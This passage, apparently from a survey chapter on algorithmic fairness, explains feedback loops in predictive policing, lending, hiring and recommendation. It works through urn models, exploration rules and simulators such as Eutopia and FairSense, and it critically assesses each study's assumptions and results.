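In that result, the algorithm was only repeating a pattern already in the records, so there was no feedback loop. To add one, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would observe 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added the extra crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

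The 20% figure was an assumption, so the simulation shows how the algorithm responds when police find more crime, but not whether real patrols find more. The comparison with actual drug use also assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum notes in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it leaves drug crime out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair objection, because victims usually report burglaries and car thefts themselves, which makes those records less dependent on where officers patrol. But outsiders could not easily check how the product behaved in use. The Markup (2021) reported that there had been few independent reviews of such software because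 vendors had not released their raw data.

### An urn with two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the loop to a model simple enough to solve. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B. Each day has three steps:

1. The system draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour, and puts the ball back.
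2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the system adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, but past policing has left 60 red balls and 40 black ones. The officer goes to A on about 60% of days and makes about 60% of the finds there, so the new records match the old ones and the split has no tendency to move towards half.

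A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. With 60 and 40 balls at the start, the share will almost certainly end up between 45% and 75%. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so a few chance finds in the first weeks can permanently determine where police go.

If the crime rates differ at all, the patrols eventually all go to the area with more crime. In Ensign and colleagues' example, the rates are 10% and 11%, and the second area ends up with every patrol. Their target is to match each area's share of patrols to its share of crime, which would be 48% and 52%.

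The runaway can be very slow, though. In the basic urn, A's record grows in proportion to B's record raised to the power 10/11. Starting from an even split, B's record would have to become about 86 times longer before B got 60% of patrols, and about 30 billion times longer before it got 90%. The runaway is much faster when crime rates are further apart. It is also much faster when the system discards old records, because each new find then makes up a larger share of the record.

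### Counting fewer of the expected finds

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by discarding some of the crimes the officer finds. When the officer finds a crime in one area, the system adds it to the record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. The table shows the 60/40 example over 100 days, assuming that the officer finds a crime on half of all visits and that the split stays at 60/40.

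| | Area A | Area B | A's share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record at the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Finds in 100 days | 30 | 20 | |
| New record if every find counts | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Finds that count under the correction | 40% of 30 = 12 | 60% of 20 = 12 | |
| New record under the correction | 72 | 52 | 58% |

Since both areas now grow by the same amount, A's head start matters less over time. After 1,000 days, A's share is about 53%. If crime rates differ, the areas grow in proportion to those rates, so the split moves towards the true split. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

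Ensign and colleagues tested the correction with the Oakland data, using the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded drug crime. The first had 609 past incidents and the second had 379. Based on estimated drug use, the first should get 56.7% of the patrols sent to the two. The uncorrected urn eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected urn approached the right split. The researchers then filtered the data going into PredPol's algorithm in the same way, without changing the algorithm. The predictions, which had varied wildly between simulated years, now stayed around the right split, although they were still noisy.

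Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because these reports arrive whether or not an officer is present. If reports and finds have equal weight and both reflect true crime rates, the share x of patrols going to A settles where

x = (a + xa) / (a + b + xa + (1 − x)b),

with a and b as the two crime rates. For the same two neighbourhoods, a is 3.69 incidents a day and b is 2.82, which gives a share of about 60% instead of 56.7%. That is an error, but a far smaller one than sending every patrol to one place. In the simulations with PredPol's algorithm, however, runaway feedback seemed to remain a problem even with many reported crimes.

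The correction requires records that separate incidents officers discover from those residents report, along with the probability that the system would choose each area. A department that always patrols the top-ranked areas has no useful probabilities. If area A gets every patrol, the rule discards every incident officers discover there and provides no information about area B. The department therefore has to send some patrols to areas that look quiet.

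The correction also can't fix biased recording. Suppose crime is equally common in areas A and B, but officers in A stop more people and so find twice as many crimes per visit. The corrected system will send two-thirds of patrols to A, because it removes only the effect of how often officers go there. The same problem arises if residents of one area report more of the crimes they see. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if recorded crime doesn't track true crime.

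They did not test what happens when the correction ends, but the urn model implies that with equal crime rates and a long, permanent record, the split would stay close to where the correction left it. With unequal rates, the runaway feedback would start again. If the system discards old records, as PredPol does, chance alone would eventually send every patrol to one area even when crime rates are equal. In most realistic cases, then, the correction keeps the gap from growing only while it is in place.

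### Why mistaken refusals last

Lenders and employers face a more extreme version of the problem, because nobody else reports the missing outcomes. A lender that earns $100 on a repaid $1,000 loan and loses $1,000 on a default needs at least a 91% chance of repayment. Suppose it believes that applicants from group B repay 85% of the time, when they actually repay 95% of the time. It refuses them all, sees no repayments from B, and never discovers the mistake.

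The lender would correct the opposite mistake. If it believed that 95% of the group would repay and the truth were 85%, it would make the loans and soon notice the defaults. Selective labels therefore allow errors against a group to persist, while errors in its favour are corrected.

Exploration can end this. Suppose the lender makes 100 trial loans to B. If the true repayment rate is 95%, it earns about $4,500 and finds out that B's applicants are profitable. If the rate is 85%, it loses about $6,500 and goes back to refusing them. In the first case the trial loans can stop, because a profit-seeking lender would now lend to B anyway. Exploration is a good candidate for breaking the feedback loop lastingly, as long as the lender refused B because it didn't know the group's repayment rate, and that rate doesn't change later.

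A lender that wants to monitor fairness has to estimate whether the people it refused would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues show what accuracy is sufficient. Suppose the lender wants the true gap in qualification rates to be at most 10 points. This is guaranteed if the gap measured with predicted outcomes is at most 5 points and prediction errors distort it by at most 5. If the lender refuses half of B's applicants and overestimates the repayment rate of those refused by 12 points, while its predictions for A are accurate, the distortion is 6 points and the 10-point limit is no longer guaranteed.

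The lender can't observe the prediction error among refused applicants, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from similar people who were accepted. If half of the refused applicants but only a tenth of the accepted ones have short credit histories, each accepted person with a short history counts five times. This method fails for any type of applicant whom the lender has never accepted. The researchers therefore pool everyone accepted under all the rules the lender has tried, and their learning algorithm encourages exploration. In partly synthetic environments, the algorithm did about as well on fairness and performance as one that could see every true outcome.

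Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, focus on groups about whom lenders know less. Two applicants may have the same predicted chance of repaying, but the prediction is less certain for the one whose group has few past borrowers. Lee and colleagues argue that applicants should not be disadvantaged by uncertainty that past exclusion created. One of their rules randomly approves some applicants whose predictions have a margin of error that overlaps the cut-off.

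They compared several such rules over ten quarters of simulated lending. When the records were biased, the lenders that explored ended up with about the same profits and group gaps as each other and as a lender that didn't explore. The best method instead gave the lender an estimate of what refused loans would have earned. With biased data, it narrowed the gaps with little or no loss of profit.

It is hard to tell why this method worked. Lee and colleagues define a lender's utility so that refusing someone who would have repaid counts as a loss, but the formula they give for training the model counts it as a gain. They present the simulations as illustrations, not as tests of methods ready for use.

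### Exploration on a firm's applicant records

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used much better data, from 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire.

The researchers trained two algorithms on applicants from 2016 and 2017, then had each choose whom to interview from the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. One used supervised learning, the usual approach, and picked the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

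score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction.

Suppose two applicants each have a predicted chance of 10%. The first has a common background, and the uncertainty in the prediction is 1 percentage point. The second has an unusual background, and the uncertainty is 4 points. Their scores are about 12 and 18, so the second gets the interview. Nothing in the formula favours any demographic group, but people from groups with few past interviews tend to get somewhat larger bonuses for uncertainty.

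| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hires per 100 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10 |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 41% | 32 (estimated) |
| Exploration | 24.3% | 38% | 27 (estimated) |

About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic, so supervised learning worsened their underrepresentation, while exploration made them overrepresented. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm, the share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. They also tried supervised learning with a quota that matched interviews to the applicant pool. It yielded an estimated 10 or so hires per 100 interviews, which was low, perhaps because it had to fill a fixed number of places from each small batch of applicants, regardless of their quality.

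The estimated yields use interviewed applicants to stand in for similar applicants who weren't interviewed. This would be misleading if recruiters noticed strengths that the data don't record. Li and colleagues could test for this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters did notice such strengths, the strictest ones should have picked the best candidates, but their picks were no more likely to be hired than those of lenient recruiters.

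Because the algorithm was tested on past records rather than in a live hiring system, it could learn only from people whom both it and the recruiters had selected. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that would select 50 theatre majors for interviews when the company interviewed only five. In live use, it would get 50 results, and its estimates for theatre majors would become much more certain. With past records, it gets only five results, so its estimates remain uncertain and it keeps giving theatre majors large bonuses. The 24.3% may therefore be higher than a live system would produce after its first few months.

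The records also can't show how applicants would have responded, or what would happen if competing firms began looking for the same overlooked people. Success here means the company's own managers made an offer and the applicant accepted, so any bias in later interviews would look like low applicant quality.

Most importantly for the feedback loop, neither algorithm showed signs of learning during the 16 months. The exploring algorithm chose a more diverse group from the start because of its formula, and the share of Black and Hispanic candidates didn't trend downwards. To see any learning, the researchers had to simulate a large change, in which Black applicants' chance of being hired rose steadily to 100%. The exploring algorithm detected this quickly, while supervised learning detected it much later because it rarely selected Black applicants. In simulations where a minority group's chances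 fell instead, the exploring algorithm sharply cut the number it selected.

Exploration doesn't guarantee any group a share of interviews, because exploration bonuses shrink as data accumulate, and each group's share then depends on how its members perform.

### Who pays for the experiment

A common objection to exploration is that its harms fall on the people in the experiment, while most of the benefits go to later applicants and the institution. For example, when a borrower defaults on a trial loan, the lender still learns something, but the borrower gets only a damaged credit record.

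How much exploration burdens people depends on the decision. An unsuccessful interview takes some of an applicant's time, so exploration at the interview stage is relatively easy to defend. Employers can also learn from trial periods. *Exploration for Human Capital*, a study of the job market for MBA graduates, found that firms are less willing to hire when they are uncertain about a candidate's fit, especially when firing and replacing people is expensive, and that they value probationary work for this reason. With police patrols, exploration means more police attention for residents of places that had given little reason for it.

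Exploration can also take opportunities from other people, because when the number of interviews is fixed, interviewing an applicant with an unusual background means not interviewing someone else. In Li and colleagues' test, Asian applicants' share of interviews fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43% with exploration, while White applicants' share hardly changed.

Lee and colleagues also warn that exploration could conflict with non-discrimination law, because it usually involves chance and two applicants with the same record may get different answers. They consider this most worrying when decisions have a large effect on people's lives, when similar people must get similar treatment, or when there are too few decisions for the learning to be worthwhile. They cite a study by Kilbertus and colleagues (2020) in which policies that explored did not overtake a fixed rule until the fiftieth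 round.

Some designs limit the harm. Kilbertus and colleagues approve everyone whom the model expects to be worth approving and decide at random only for the rest, so no promising applicant is refused by chance. A lender could also keep trial loans small. These measures don't remove the objection entirely, but refusing to explore also harms people. In the example above, a lender that made no trial loans would keep refusing all of B's applicants, 95% of whom would have repaid.

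### When the badly served leave

People can also leave the data by choice. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) examined services that lose the users they serve badly and then retrain on the rest. In *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction*, Jin, Xie and colleagues (2026) show that this retraining can reach a stable state in which a group has almost vanished.

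In one of their simulations, two groups use the same service, but a setting of 0.3 would suit group A best and 0.7 would suit group B best. A starts with 30% of the users. The setting with the lowest average squared error is 0.58, which gives A an error of 0.28² = 0.078 and B an error of 0.12² = 0.014. A group's share in the next round depends on its current share and on how its error compares with the other group's, with a floor that stops either from disappearing.

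With the original simulation's random noise and a minor technical term left out, A's share falls to 24% after one round, 18% after two and 7% after five, then settles at about 4%. By then the average error across all users looks very low, because almost everyone left is in B.

An even split is also an equilibrium, but an unstable one. If a temporary programme raised A's share to 45%, the share would fall back to about 4% after the programme ended. Only a programme that made A the majority would have a lasting effect, and it would drive out B.

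Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy was to train the service for the worst plausible mix of users instead of the actual mix. This protects small groups without requiring the service to know who belongs to them. Jin and colleagues show that it can overcorrect. In their example, one group wants a setting of 1, the other wants −1, and the first group makes up 40% of users. Training for the worst case gives the first group a weight of 60%, which moves the setting to 0.2. That attracts more of the first group, raising its share of users to 60%. The second group is now the smaller one, so training gives it the 60% weight and the setting moves to −0.2. The setting then alternates between these two values forever.

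Another common approach, penalising the variance in error between groups, can also prevent retraining from converging. Jin and colleagues propose penalising the square of each group's error instead. This gives disproportionate weight to large errors while keeping the mathematical properties that make retraining converge. A variant penalises each person's squared error, so it works without data on group membership.

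The researchers consider two groups whose sizes depend on how well the service works for them. They prove that strengthening the group penalty never widens the gap in error between the groups, provided the larger group always has the lower error. But the gap may not close. In a test that combined real credit data with invented behaviour, the group penalty left it almost unchanged at about 0.047, while the individual penalty reduced it considerably more.

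Retraining is guaranteed to settle down only when there is a single stable state, with or without the penalty, which excludes cases like the 30/70 example. Having a single stable state also means the penalty has to be permanent, because if the service dropped it, retraining would bring back the original state and the original gap in error.

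## Lending simulations and policies that plan ahead

The models in the last two sections isolate one or two feedback loops, so they are simple enough to solve on paper. In a real lending market, approvals change people's wealth, wealth changes who applies, and the lender learns only from the loans it makes. Researchers usually study such combinations in computer simulations. They also test most forward-looking interventions this way, since a simulated lender can make mistakes for thousands of rounds without hurting anyone.

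### Putting a price on the gap

A lender that plans ahead needs a state, an action, a transition and a reward, as in the Eutopia simulator of Palit and colleagues. The state is 12 numbers about the applicant and the market, including the applicant's wealth and group, the size of the loan, and each group's average wealth and past default rate. The action is to approve or refuse the loan. In the transition, a borrower who repays gains 17% of the loan (a 35% return minus 18% interest), while a default or a refusal leaves the applicant's wealth unchanged. The groups' new wealth then affects how many of their members apply.

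Without a fairness term, the reward is profit. On a typical loan of $30,000, the lender earns $5,400 if the borrower repays and loses $30,000 if the borrower defaults, so it breaks even at a default risk of 15.3%.

The fairness term adds a bonus for wealth that a loan is likely to create in the poorer group, and subtracts the same amount for wealth it is likely to create in the richer group. Its weight is the profit that the lender will give up for one average loan's worth of borrower gains. With a weight of $1,870, which Palit and colleagues use for their main result, the lender's limits change like this:

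| | Value to the lender if the borrower repays | Highest default risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | $5,400 | 15.3% |
| Applicant from the poorer group | $7,270 | 19.5% |
| Applicant from the richer group | $3,530 | 10.5% |

These limits apply to a lender that considers each loan separately. A lender that plans ahead also counts the future applications a loan will bring, so its limits will differ.

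One common way to choose the weight is to start with a guess and raise it for as long as the gap stays above a limit. Eutopia sets the limit at 12% of average wealth and adjusts the weight after every "episode" of 200 decision steps. If the gap is 18%, the weight rises by 0.05 (in thousands of dollars), and if the gap is 6%, it falls by the same amount.

The weight can keep costing the lender money long after the gap has closed. Its maximum is 10, and it falls by only 0.1 per episode even when the gap is zero. A lender whose weight has reached the maximum therefore needs about 100 episodes without a gap before it again puts profit first.

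### Trial and error, or solving for a target

One of the two main ways to find a good policy is trial and error, which Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023) use in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*. Their algorithm starts without information about how people will respond and adjusts its policy as results come in. It allows lower profit or less fairness for a while to reach a better equilibrium. Their experiments simulate the population using evolutionary game theory, in which successful behaviour becomes more common, and use real data only for the starting point.

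Trial and error doesn't require a model of the borrowers, but its main problem is that it takes a long time. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) point out in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* that common datasets measure reoffending after two years, students take three to six years to graduate, and some loans run for 30 years. An algorithm that needed ten rounds of feedback, each lasting two years, would take 20 years to learn. Meanwhile, two identical applicants could get different decisions because one applied just before an update and the other just after.

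Rateike and colleagues instead use past records to estimate how people's scores respond to decisions. They then choose the equilibrium they want and solve for a fixed rule that leads to it.

Suppose everyone has either a low or a high credit score, and 10% of high scorers fall to a low score each round. A loan lifts a low scorer to a high score 30% of the time in group A but 20% of the time in group B. The lender wants both groups to settle at 60% high scorers. At that level, 6 out of every 100 people fall each round, so 6 of the 40 low scorers have to rise. The lender needs to approve 20 of those 40 in group A and 30 in group B.

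Under this rule, both groups approach 60% high scorers from any starting point, closing a quarter of the remaining distance each round. A one-off subsidy that raised B from 20% to 50% high scorers would bring B close to 60% sooner but wouldn't change where it settles. If the lender later approved only half of B's low scorers, as it does in A, B would settle at 50%.

Rateike and colleagues draw the same general conclusion about one-off subsidies. Their method requires each group to have only one equilibrium under the chosen rule, to guarantee that the rule works from any starting point. If the old rule also had a single equilibrium, returning to it would restore the old gap, so the new rule would not have permanently broken the feedback loop.

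They tested the method on credit scores grouped into four levels, with invented responses to loans. The resulting rule met equal opportunity to within one percentage point and was only slightly less profitable than a short-sighted lender with no fairness constraint. A short-sighted lender required to meet equal opportunity ended up lending to everyone.

The harder test is planning without knowing how people respond. For this, the researchers simulated 200 rounds of decisions, starting from US criminal justice records and limiting the gap in equal opportunity to one percentage point.

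| How the algorithm learned people's responses | Gap at equilibrium | Average gap over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| It knew them from the start | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| From past records only | 7.0 points | 6.5 points |
| By trial and error, starting from a guess | 8.0 points | 7.7 points |
| From past records, then ten rounds of updates | 1.0 points | 2.5 points |

Combining past records with trial and error nearly met the limit, though neither was enough alone. The decision-maker gained almost as much per round at equilibrium with past records only (0.0486) as with perfect knowledge (0.0489). An institution that tracked only its own gains would therefore not have noticed that its gap was seven times the limit.

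### Fairness now or later

Even with perfect knowledge, the average gap over the 200 rounds was nearly twice the gap at equilibrium, because the rule takes time to work. Early applicants therefore get less equal treatment than later ones.

*Striking A Balance In Fairness For Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats traditional fairness criteria and long-term fairness as separate requirements that may conflict, and tries to build both into the algorithm. The conflict between fairness and profit may be easier to resolve. In a model from *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023), the two goals conflict in the short term but align in the long term.

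A market that becomes fairer later doesn't help someone who applies only in the first year. Rateike and colleagues suggest using subsidies in the early period and relying on the lending rule in the long run. Their simulations suggest that this can meet both the early and long-run requirements, although someone has to pay for the subsidies.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Tier Balancing* that, in general, no one-round decision rule can reach their long-term goal. In their model, people have a hidden economic status that equals their chance of repaying. Each round, approval raises it by a fixed percentage and refusal lowers it by the same percentage. Being able or unable to repay has a similar effect, with its own percentage. If both percentages are 10%, one round can multiply a person's status by at most 1.2 and at least 0.8. Someone at 0.3 can then reach 0.36 at best, while someone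 at 0.6 cannot fall below 0.48, so closing the gap takes more than one round whatever the lender decides.

### When one round is misleading

Early work on delayed impact considered only one round of lending. Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a set of components for building simple simulations, made it easier to study effects over many rounds. D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues used it in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020).

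As Palit and colleagues summarise the result, a lender that met equal opportunity in every round harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while a lender that maximised profit did not. In the one-round test by Liu and colleagues, equal opportunity did not lower black borrowers' average score. A rule that looks safe after one round can therefore cause harm after many, even though the simulated applicants were the same people throughout.

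*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) made it easier to see which assumptions produce such results. It represents each model as a graph, with an arrow from one quantity to another if the first affects the second. Each arrow has its own equation, so a researcher can replace one assumption without changing the rest.

For example, they added a credit bureau to the model by Liu and colleagues and had it raise every score below 600 to 600. This was meant to help minority applicants without considering anyone's group. But if the bank's cut-off for the minority group is below 600, the bank lends to everyone in that group, including people who will probably default, and the group's average outcome gets worse. The damage was greater under demographic parity than under equal opportunity, because parity led the bank to approve more of the people whose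 scores the bureau had raised.

Creager and colleagues also tested what happens when a model is wrong about repayment. In one test, the lender used a single repayment rate for each score, although the true rates differed by group. In another, the borrowers themselves repaid at that single rate. Over several rounds, the lender's profits hardly changed in either test, but the groups' outcomes changed much more, especially in the second. Like the results from Rateike and colleagues, this suggests that profit is a poor measure of whether a long-term fairness plan is working.

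### What Eutopia's lenders did

Eutopia (2026) is among the most detailed of these simulators. It simulates 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth depends on their predicted incomes in US census data. Palit and colleagues trained each lending algorithm for 1,000 episodes and then deployed it for 3,000 more. They repeated this ten times with different random numbers.

The table shows four versions of their lender, which differ in what they penalise and in whether the penalty's weight can change. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, so a gap of 46.5 means men were $46,500 ahead on average. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the ten runs.

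| Lender | Final wealth gap | Profit | Loans per man / woman | Men / women who never got a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit only | 1,181 ± 110 | 7.50 million | not reported | not reported |
| Penalises the gap in approvals of creditworthy applicants | 1,087 ± 332 | 7.44 million | 318 / 80 | 24% / 21% |
| Penalises the wealth gap, with a weight that rises while the gap is too large | 72 ± 298 | 1.30 million | 243 / 227 | 0% / 0% |
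| Penalises the wealth gap, with a fixed weight | 46.5 ± 82 | 4.91 million | 174 / 161 | 1% / 1% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that fairness measures should target outcomes such as wealth. The fixed-weight version kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit while preventing most of the gap.

The gap still grew in absolute terms, from 13.2 to 46.5 even in the best result in the table. That is fairly small compared with the rise of about 750 in women's average wealth in that version. Of the simple rules tested, refusing everyone produced the smallest final gap, but it only kept the gap at 13.2 and made nobody richer.

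The good financial result also depends on the fixed weight. With the rising weight, the lender made only 17% of the maximum profit. The weight swung between its minimum and maximum, and was at the maximum for about half of all episodes. This lender approved about three-quarters of applications, including many that lost money, and earned about $270 per loan. The lender with the fixed weight approved 58–59%, mostly safer borrowers, and earned about $1,260 per loan. Palit and colleagues chose the fixed weight after seeing where the weights in two of their training runs crossed, so a real lender would have to find a suitable value some other way.

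### Why equal approval rates were not enough

The lender that penalised unequal approvals met its target almost immediately. Its fairness weight fell from 0.5 to nearly zero within 40 episodes, after which the lender was maximising profit.

The target was easy to meet because of how the researchers assigned risk. In both groups, the richest person has a 5% risk of default, the poorest has a 25% risk, and everyone else falls in between according to their rank. A lender that only wants profit will approve about the safest half of each group. This already gives creditworthy men and women similar approval rates, so the constraint required little change from the lender.

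The lender approved 65% of applications from each group, but men got about four times as many loans as women because wealthier groups in Eutopia apply more. If men's average wealth is 10% above the overall average and women's is 10% below, men's basic application rate is 1.5 times women's. Men made 5.8 million applications and women made 1.5 million. The loans made men wealthier, which led to still more applications.

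The gap stayed below 150 for the first 900 episodes but reached 1,087 by the end. An evaluator who stopped after 900 episodes might have thought that equal opportunity was working well, even though the constraint had stopped having any effect more than 800 episodes earlier.

The wealth penalty remained useful for longer because it targets the wealth gap between men and women, which the feedback loop keeps widening. When the gap grew again in men's favor, the penalty made lending to women more attractive.

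### How reliable the result is

Palit and colleagues' main figures are averages across runs, which hide a lot of variation. If men finish 100 ahead in one run and women finish 100 ahead in another, the average gap is zero even though neither run ended in equality. For the lender with the rising weight, the gap between the groups' average wealth across all runs was 72, but the average size of the gap within each run was 252. With the fixed weight, a standard deviation of 82 around a gap of 46.5 suggests that women probably finished ahead in some runs.

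Changing the simulator's settings can greatly change the gap. When the researchers doubled the strength of the population's response to lending, the average gap within each run rose from 252 to 1,201, with a standard deviation of 1,193. The lender controlled the gap in some runs but not in others. Halving the strength reduced the gap to 96. These tests used the rising weight, so they don't show how robust the fixed weight is.

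Palit and colleagues also argue that the lender's algorithm needs to account for how people respond to its decisions. Their algorithm does this by running a simplified copy of the simulator's equations before each update. No real lender has an equally accurate model of its market, so the results may be too optimistic.

An ordinary algorithm that ignored these responses did better on both measures. When it penalised the wealth gap, it ended with a gap of 8 and a profit of 5.26 million. Palit and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it learned nearly the same cut-off for most fairness goals, which made it unsuitable for comparing them. That choice is reasonable, but the result still weakens the case that a lender must model people's responses to achieve equality.

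The same algorithm ended with a gap of 1,511 when it penalised unequal approvals instead. Yet its approval rates were almost the same in both cases, at 53% for men and 55% for women. Small differences in who gets loans, or when, may therefore matter more than the overall approval rate.

### Whether it escapes delayed impact

Palit and colleagues say that penalising the wealth gap "finally refutes the delayed impact of fairness". The term originally referred to a fairness rule causing a bank to lend to people who then default and end up worse off, which their simulator can't test.

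In Eutopia, a borrower who defaults loses nothing, and every borrower has at least a 75% chance of repaying. Even if defaulting hurt a borrower twice as much as repaying helped, as in the model by Liu and colleagues, the riskiest borrower would still gain on average, because 0.75 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25. To reproduce the harm in that model, the simulator would need both a penalty for default and some riskier borrowers. Rateike and colleagues also made default harmless in most of their experiments.

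Eutopia reproduces a different problem, in which equal approval rates allow one group's lead to grow because its members apply more often. The wealth penalty counteracted this in most runs at the simulator's normal settings.

The penalty also never ended, so the study shows at most that it kept the gap small while it applied. The gap seems unlikely to have stayed small without it. In the version that penalised unequal approvals, men pulled far ahead after the fairness weight fell to zero. Simple rules that ignored group membership also failed to keep the gap small, and approving everyone led to a gap of 3,263.

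A lasting break is especially hard to achieve under Eutopia's assumption that each person's risk of default stays the same for life, even if they become wealthier. If greater wealth lowered that risk, a period of generous lending might reduce women's default rates, and lenders might then find it profitable to keep lending to them.

### Which settings matter most

*FairSense* runs a model under many sets of assumptions rather than one. Its lending model has 768 versions, which combine two types of lender, eight values for how the bank weighs losses against profits, four possible gains from repaying, four possible losses from defaulting, and three patterns of score changes. The researchers ran these versions 6,844 times, then used regression to estimate how much each setting contributed to the differences in results.

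The losses from defaulting range from 16 to 40 points and the gains from repaying range from 8 to 20. In the version most favourable to borrowers, a loan helps anyone with more than a 44% chance of repaying. In the least favourable, it helps only those with more than an 83% chance. One might expect this to dominate the results, but it didn't:

| Setting | Share of the differences explained |
|---|---|
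| Whether the lender maximises profit or follows equal opportunity | 77% |
| How the bank weighs losses against profits | 9% |
| The combination of these two | 9% |
| Points lost by defaulting, alone | 1% |
| Points lost by defaulting, combined with the type of lender | 1% |

The profit-maximising lender was fairer in the long run, which agrees with D'Amour and colleagues. In Eutopia, however, the profit-maximising and equal-opportunity lenders ended up with similarly large gaps.

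Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies define fairness. Eutopia uses the wealth gap, whereas this *FairSense* analysis uses the largest increase in the gap in approval rates since the first round. The *FairSense* measure favours lenders that start unfair. Suppose a profit-maximising lender's gap rises from 30 points to 32, while an equal-opportunity lender's gap rises from 5 to 15. The second lender has the smaller gap throughout, but the first gets the better score because its gap grew by only 2 points.

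The models also differ. Defaulting hurts borrowers in *FairSense* but not in Eutopia, and the richer group applies more often in Eutopia. A fair comparison would run both types of lender in one simulator and change these features one at a time, as Creager and colleagues did with their own simulator.

The 77% depends on which values the researchers tried. A setting will seem unimportant if they varied it only over a narrow range, and they can't measure the effect of a setting they never varied. For instance, all 768 versions treated default as harmful, so the analysis can't show how much that assumption matters.

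The researchers applied the same method to predictive policing. The most important setting was the share of crimes that police discover outside the predicted hotspots, which explained 69% of the differences. The share they discover inside the hotspots explained only 5%. Discovering more crime outside the hotspots made patrols fairer, which fits the earlier finding that police need some information from places where the system predicts little crime.

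This kind of check can be quick. For lending, a carefully chosen sample of 135 versions took 24 minutes instead of 2.3 hours and ranked the settings in nearly the same order. A lender could run the check before choosing a policy to see which assumptions need better evidence.

### From a simulated market to a real one

A simulation can prove that something is possible under its assumptions. Eutopia shows that two groups can have equal approval rates while one gets four times as many loans. This disproves the general claim that equal approval rates lead to equal outcomes, even if Eutopia is a poor model of any actual bank.

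Simulations also help reveal mechanisms, because researchers can observe things that no bank could. Palit and colleagues saw that the approval constraint had stopped affecting the lender long before the wealth gap became large. A real bank that noticed a growing gap would have to work out whether the cause was its own rule, a recession or a change in who was applying.

The size of an effect is much less reliable. In Eutopia, the average person receives more than 160 loans in the fixed-weight version, always for the same amount, and nobody ever loses wealth. There is no sensible way to convert 3,000 episodes into years, or a simulated gap of 46.5 into a prediction for a real bank.

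Even the direction of an effect can depend on a behavioural assumption that nobody has measured. *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024) simulates several institutions that choose from the same pool of applicants and try to select a target share from an underrepresented group. If selecting more people from the group always encourages more of them to apply, the institutions reach the target without coordinating. Under a different assumption about how people respond to role models, the same policy could steadily reduce the number of applicants from the group. Coordinating the policy across institutions could reverse the decline.

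Refusals raise a similar problem. In Eutopia, a refusal has no direct effect on whether someone applies again. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, describes a lending simulation in which people can stop applying after repeated unjust refusals, or after seeing what happens to their peers. A policy that refuses many people for a few years to reach a better equilibrium might work in Eutopia but drive applicants away in the second model.

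The *FairSense* researchers say they did not validate their simulations against the real world. They could in theory do this by deploying a system in every configuration and recording what happened, but they consider that extremely difficult and ethically questionable. Instead, they compared their results with earlier models. Agreement between models is weak evidence when the models share assumptions, and the *FairSense* lending model takes its lenders from D'Amour and colleagues and much of its setup from Liu and colleagues.

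Measuring the most important assumptions separately would be more practical. For lending, these include how much a default harms the borrower, whether a refusal discourages later applications, and whether earlier loans make people safer borrowers. Experiments that randomly vary access to credit can measure some of these effects directly, without anyone deploying a policy they expect to fail.

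## Simulations of recommendation and of models retrained on their own output

A recommender system chooses which songs, restaurants or people to show each user. Users choose mostly from what the system shows them, their choices become training data, and the next model recommends more of what the previous one showed. This feedback loop runs much faster than a lender's, because a platform quickly learns what its users chose and may retrain its model every week.

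Suppose two equally good cafés had 60 and 40 visits last month, and an app recommends only the busier one. If everyone follows the app, this month's records will show 100 visits to the first café and none to the second. Nothing in those records would lead a model trained on them to recommend the second café.

Minority groups can fare worse in this loop. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) describes an early simulation in which women were the minority of users. Retraining moved women's recorded preferences further from the original ones than it moved men's.

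### Restaurants in four American cities

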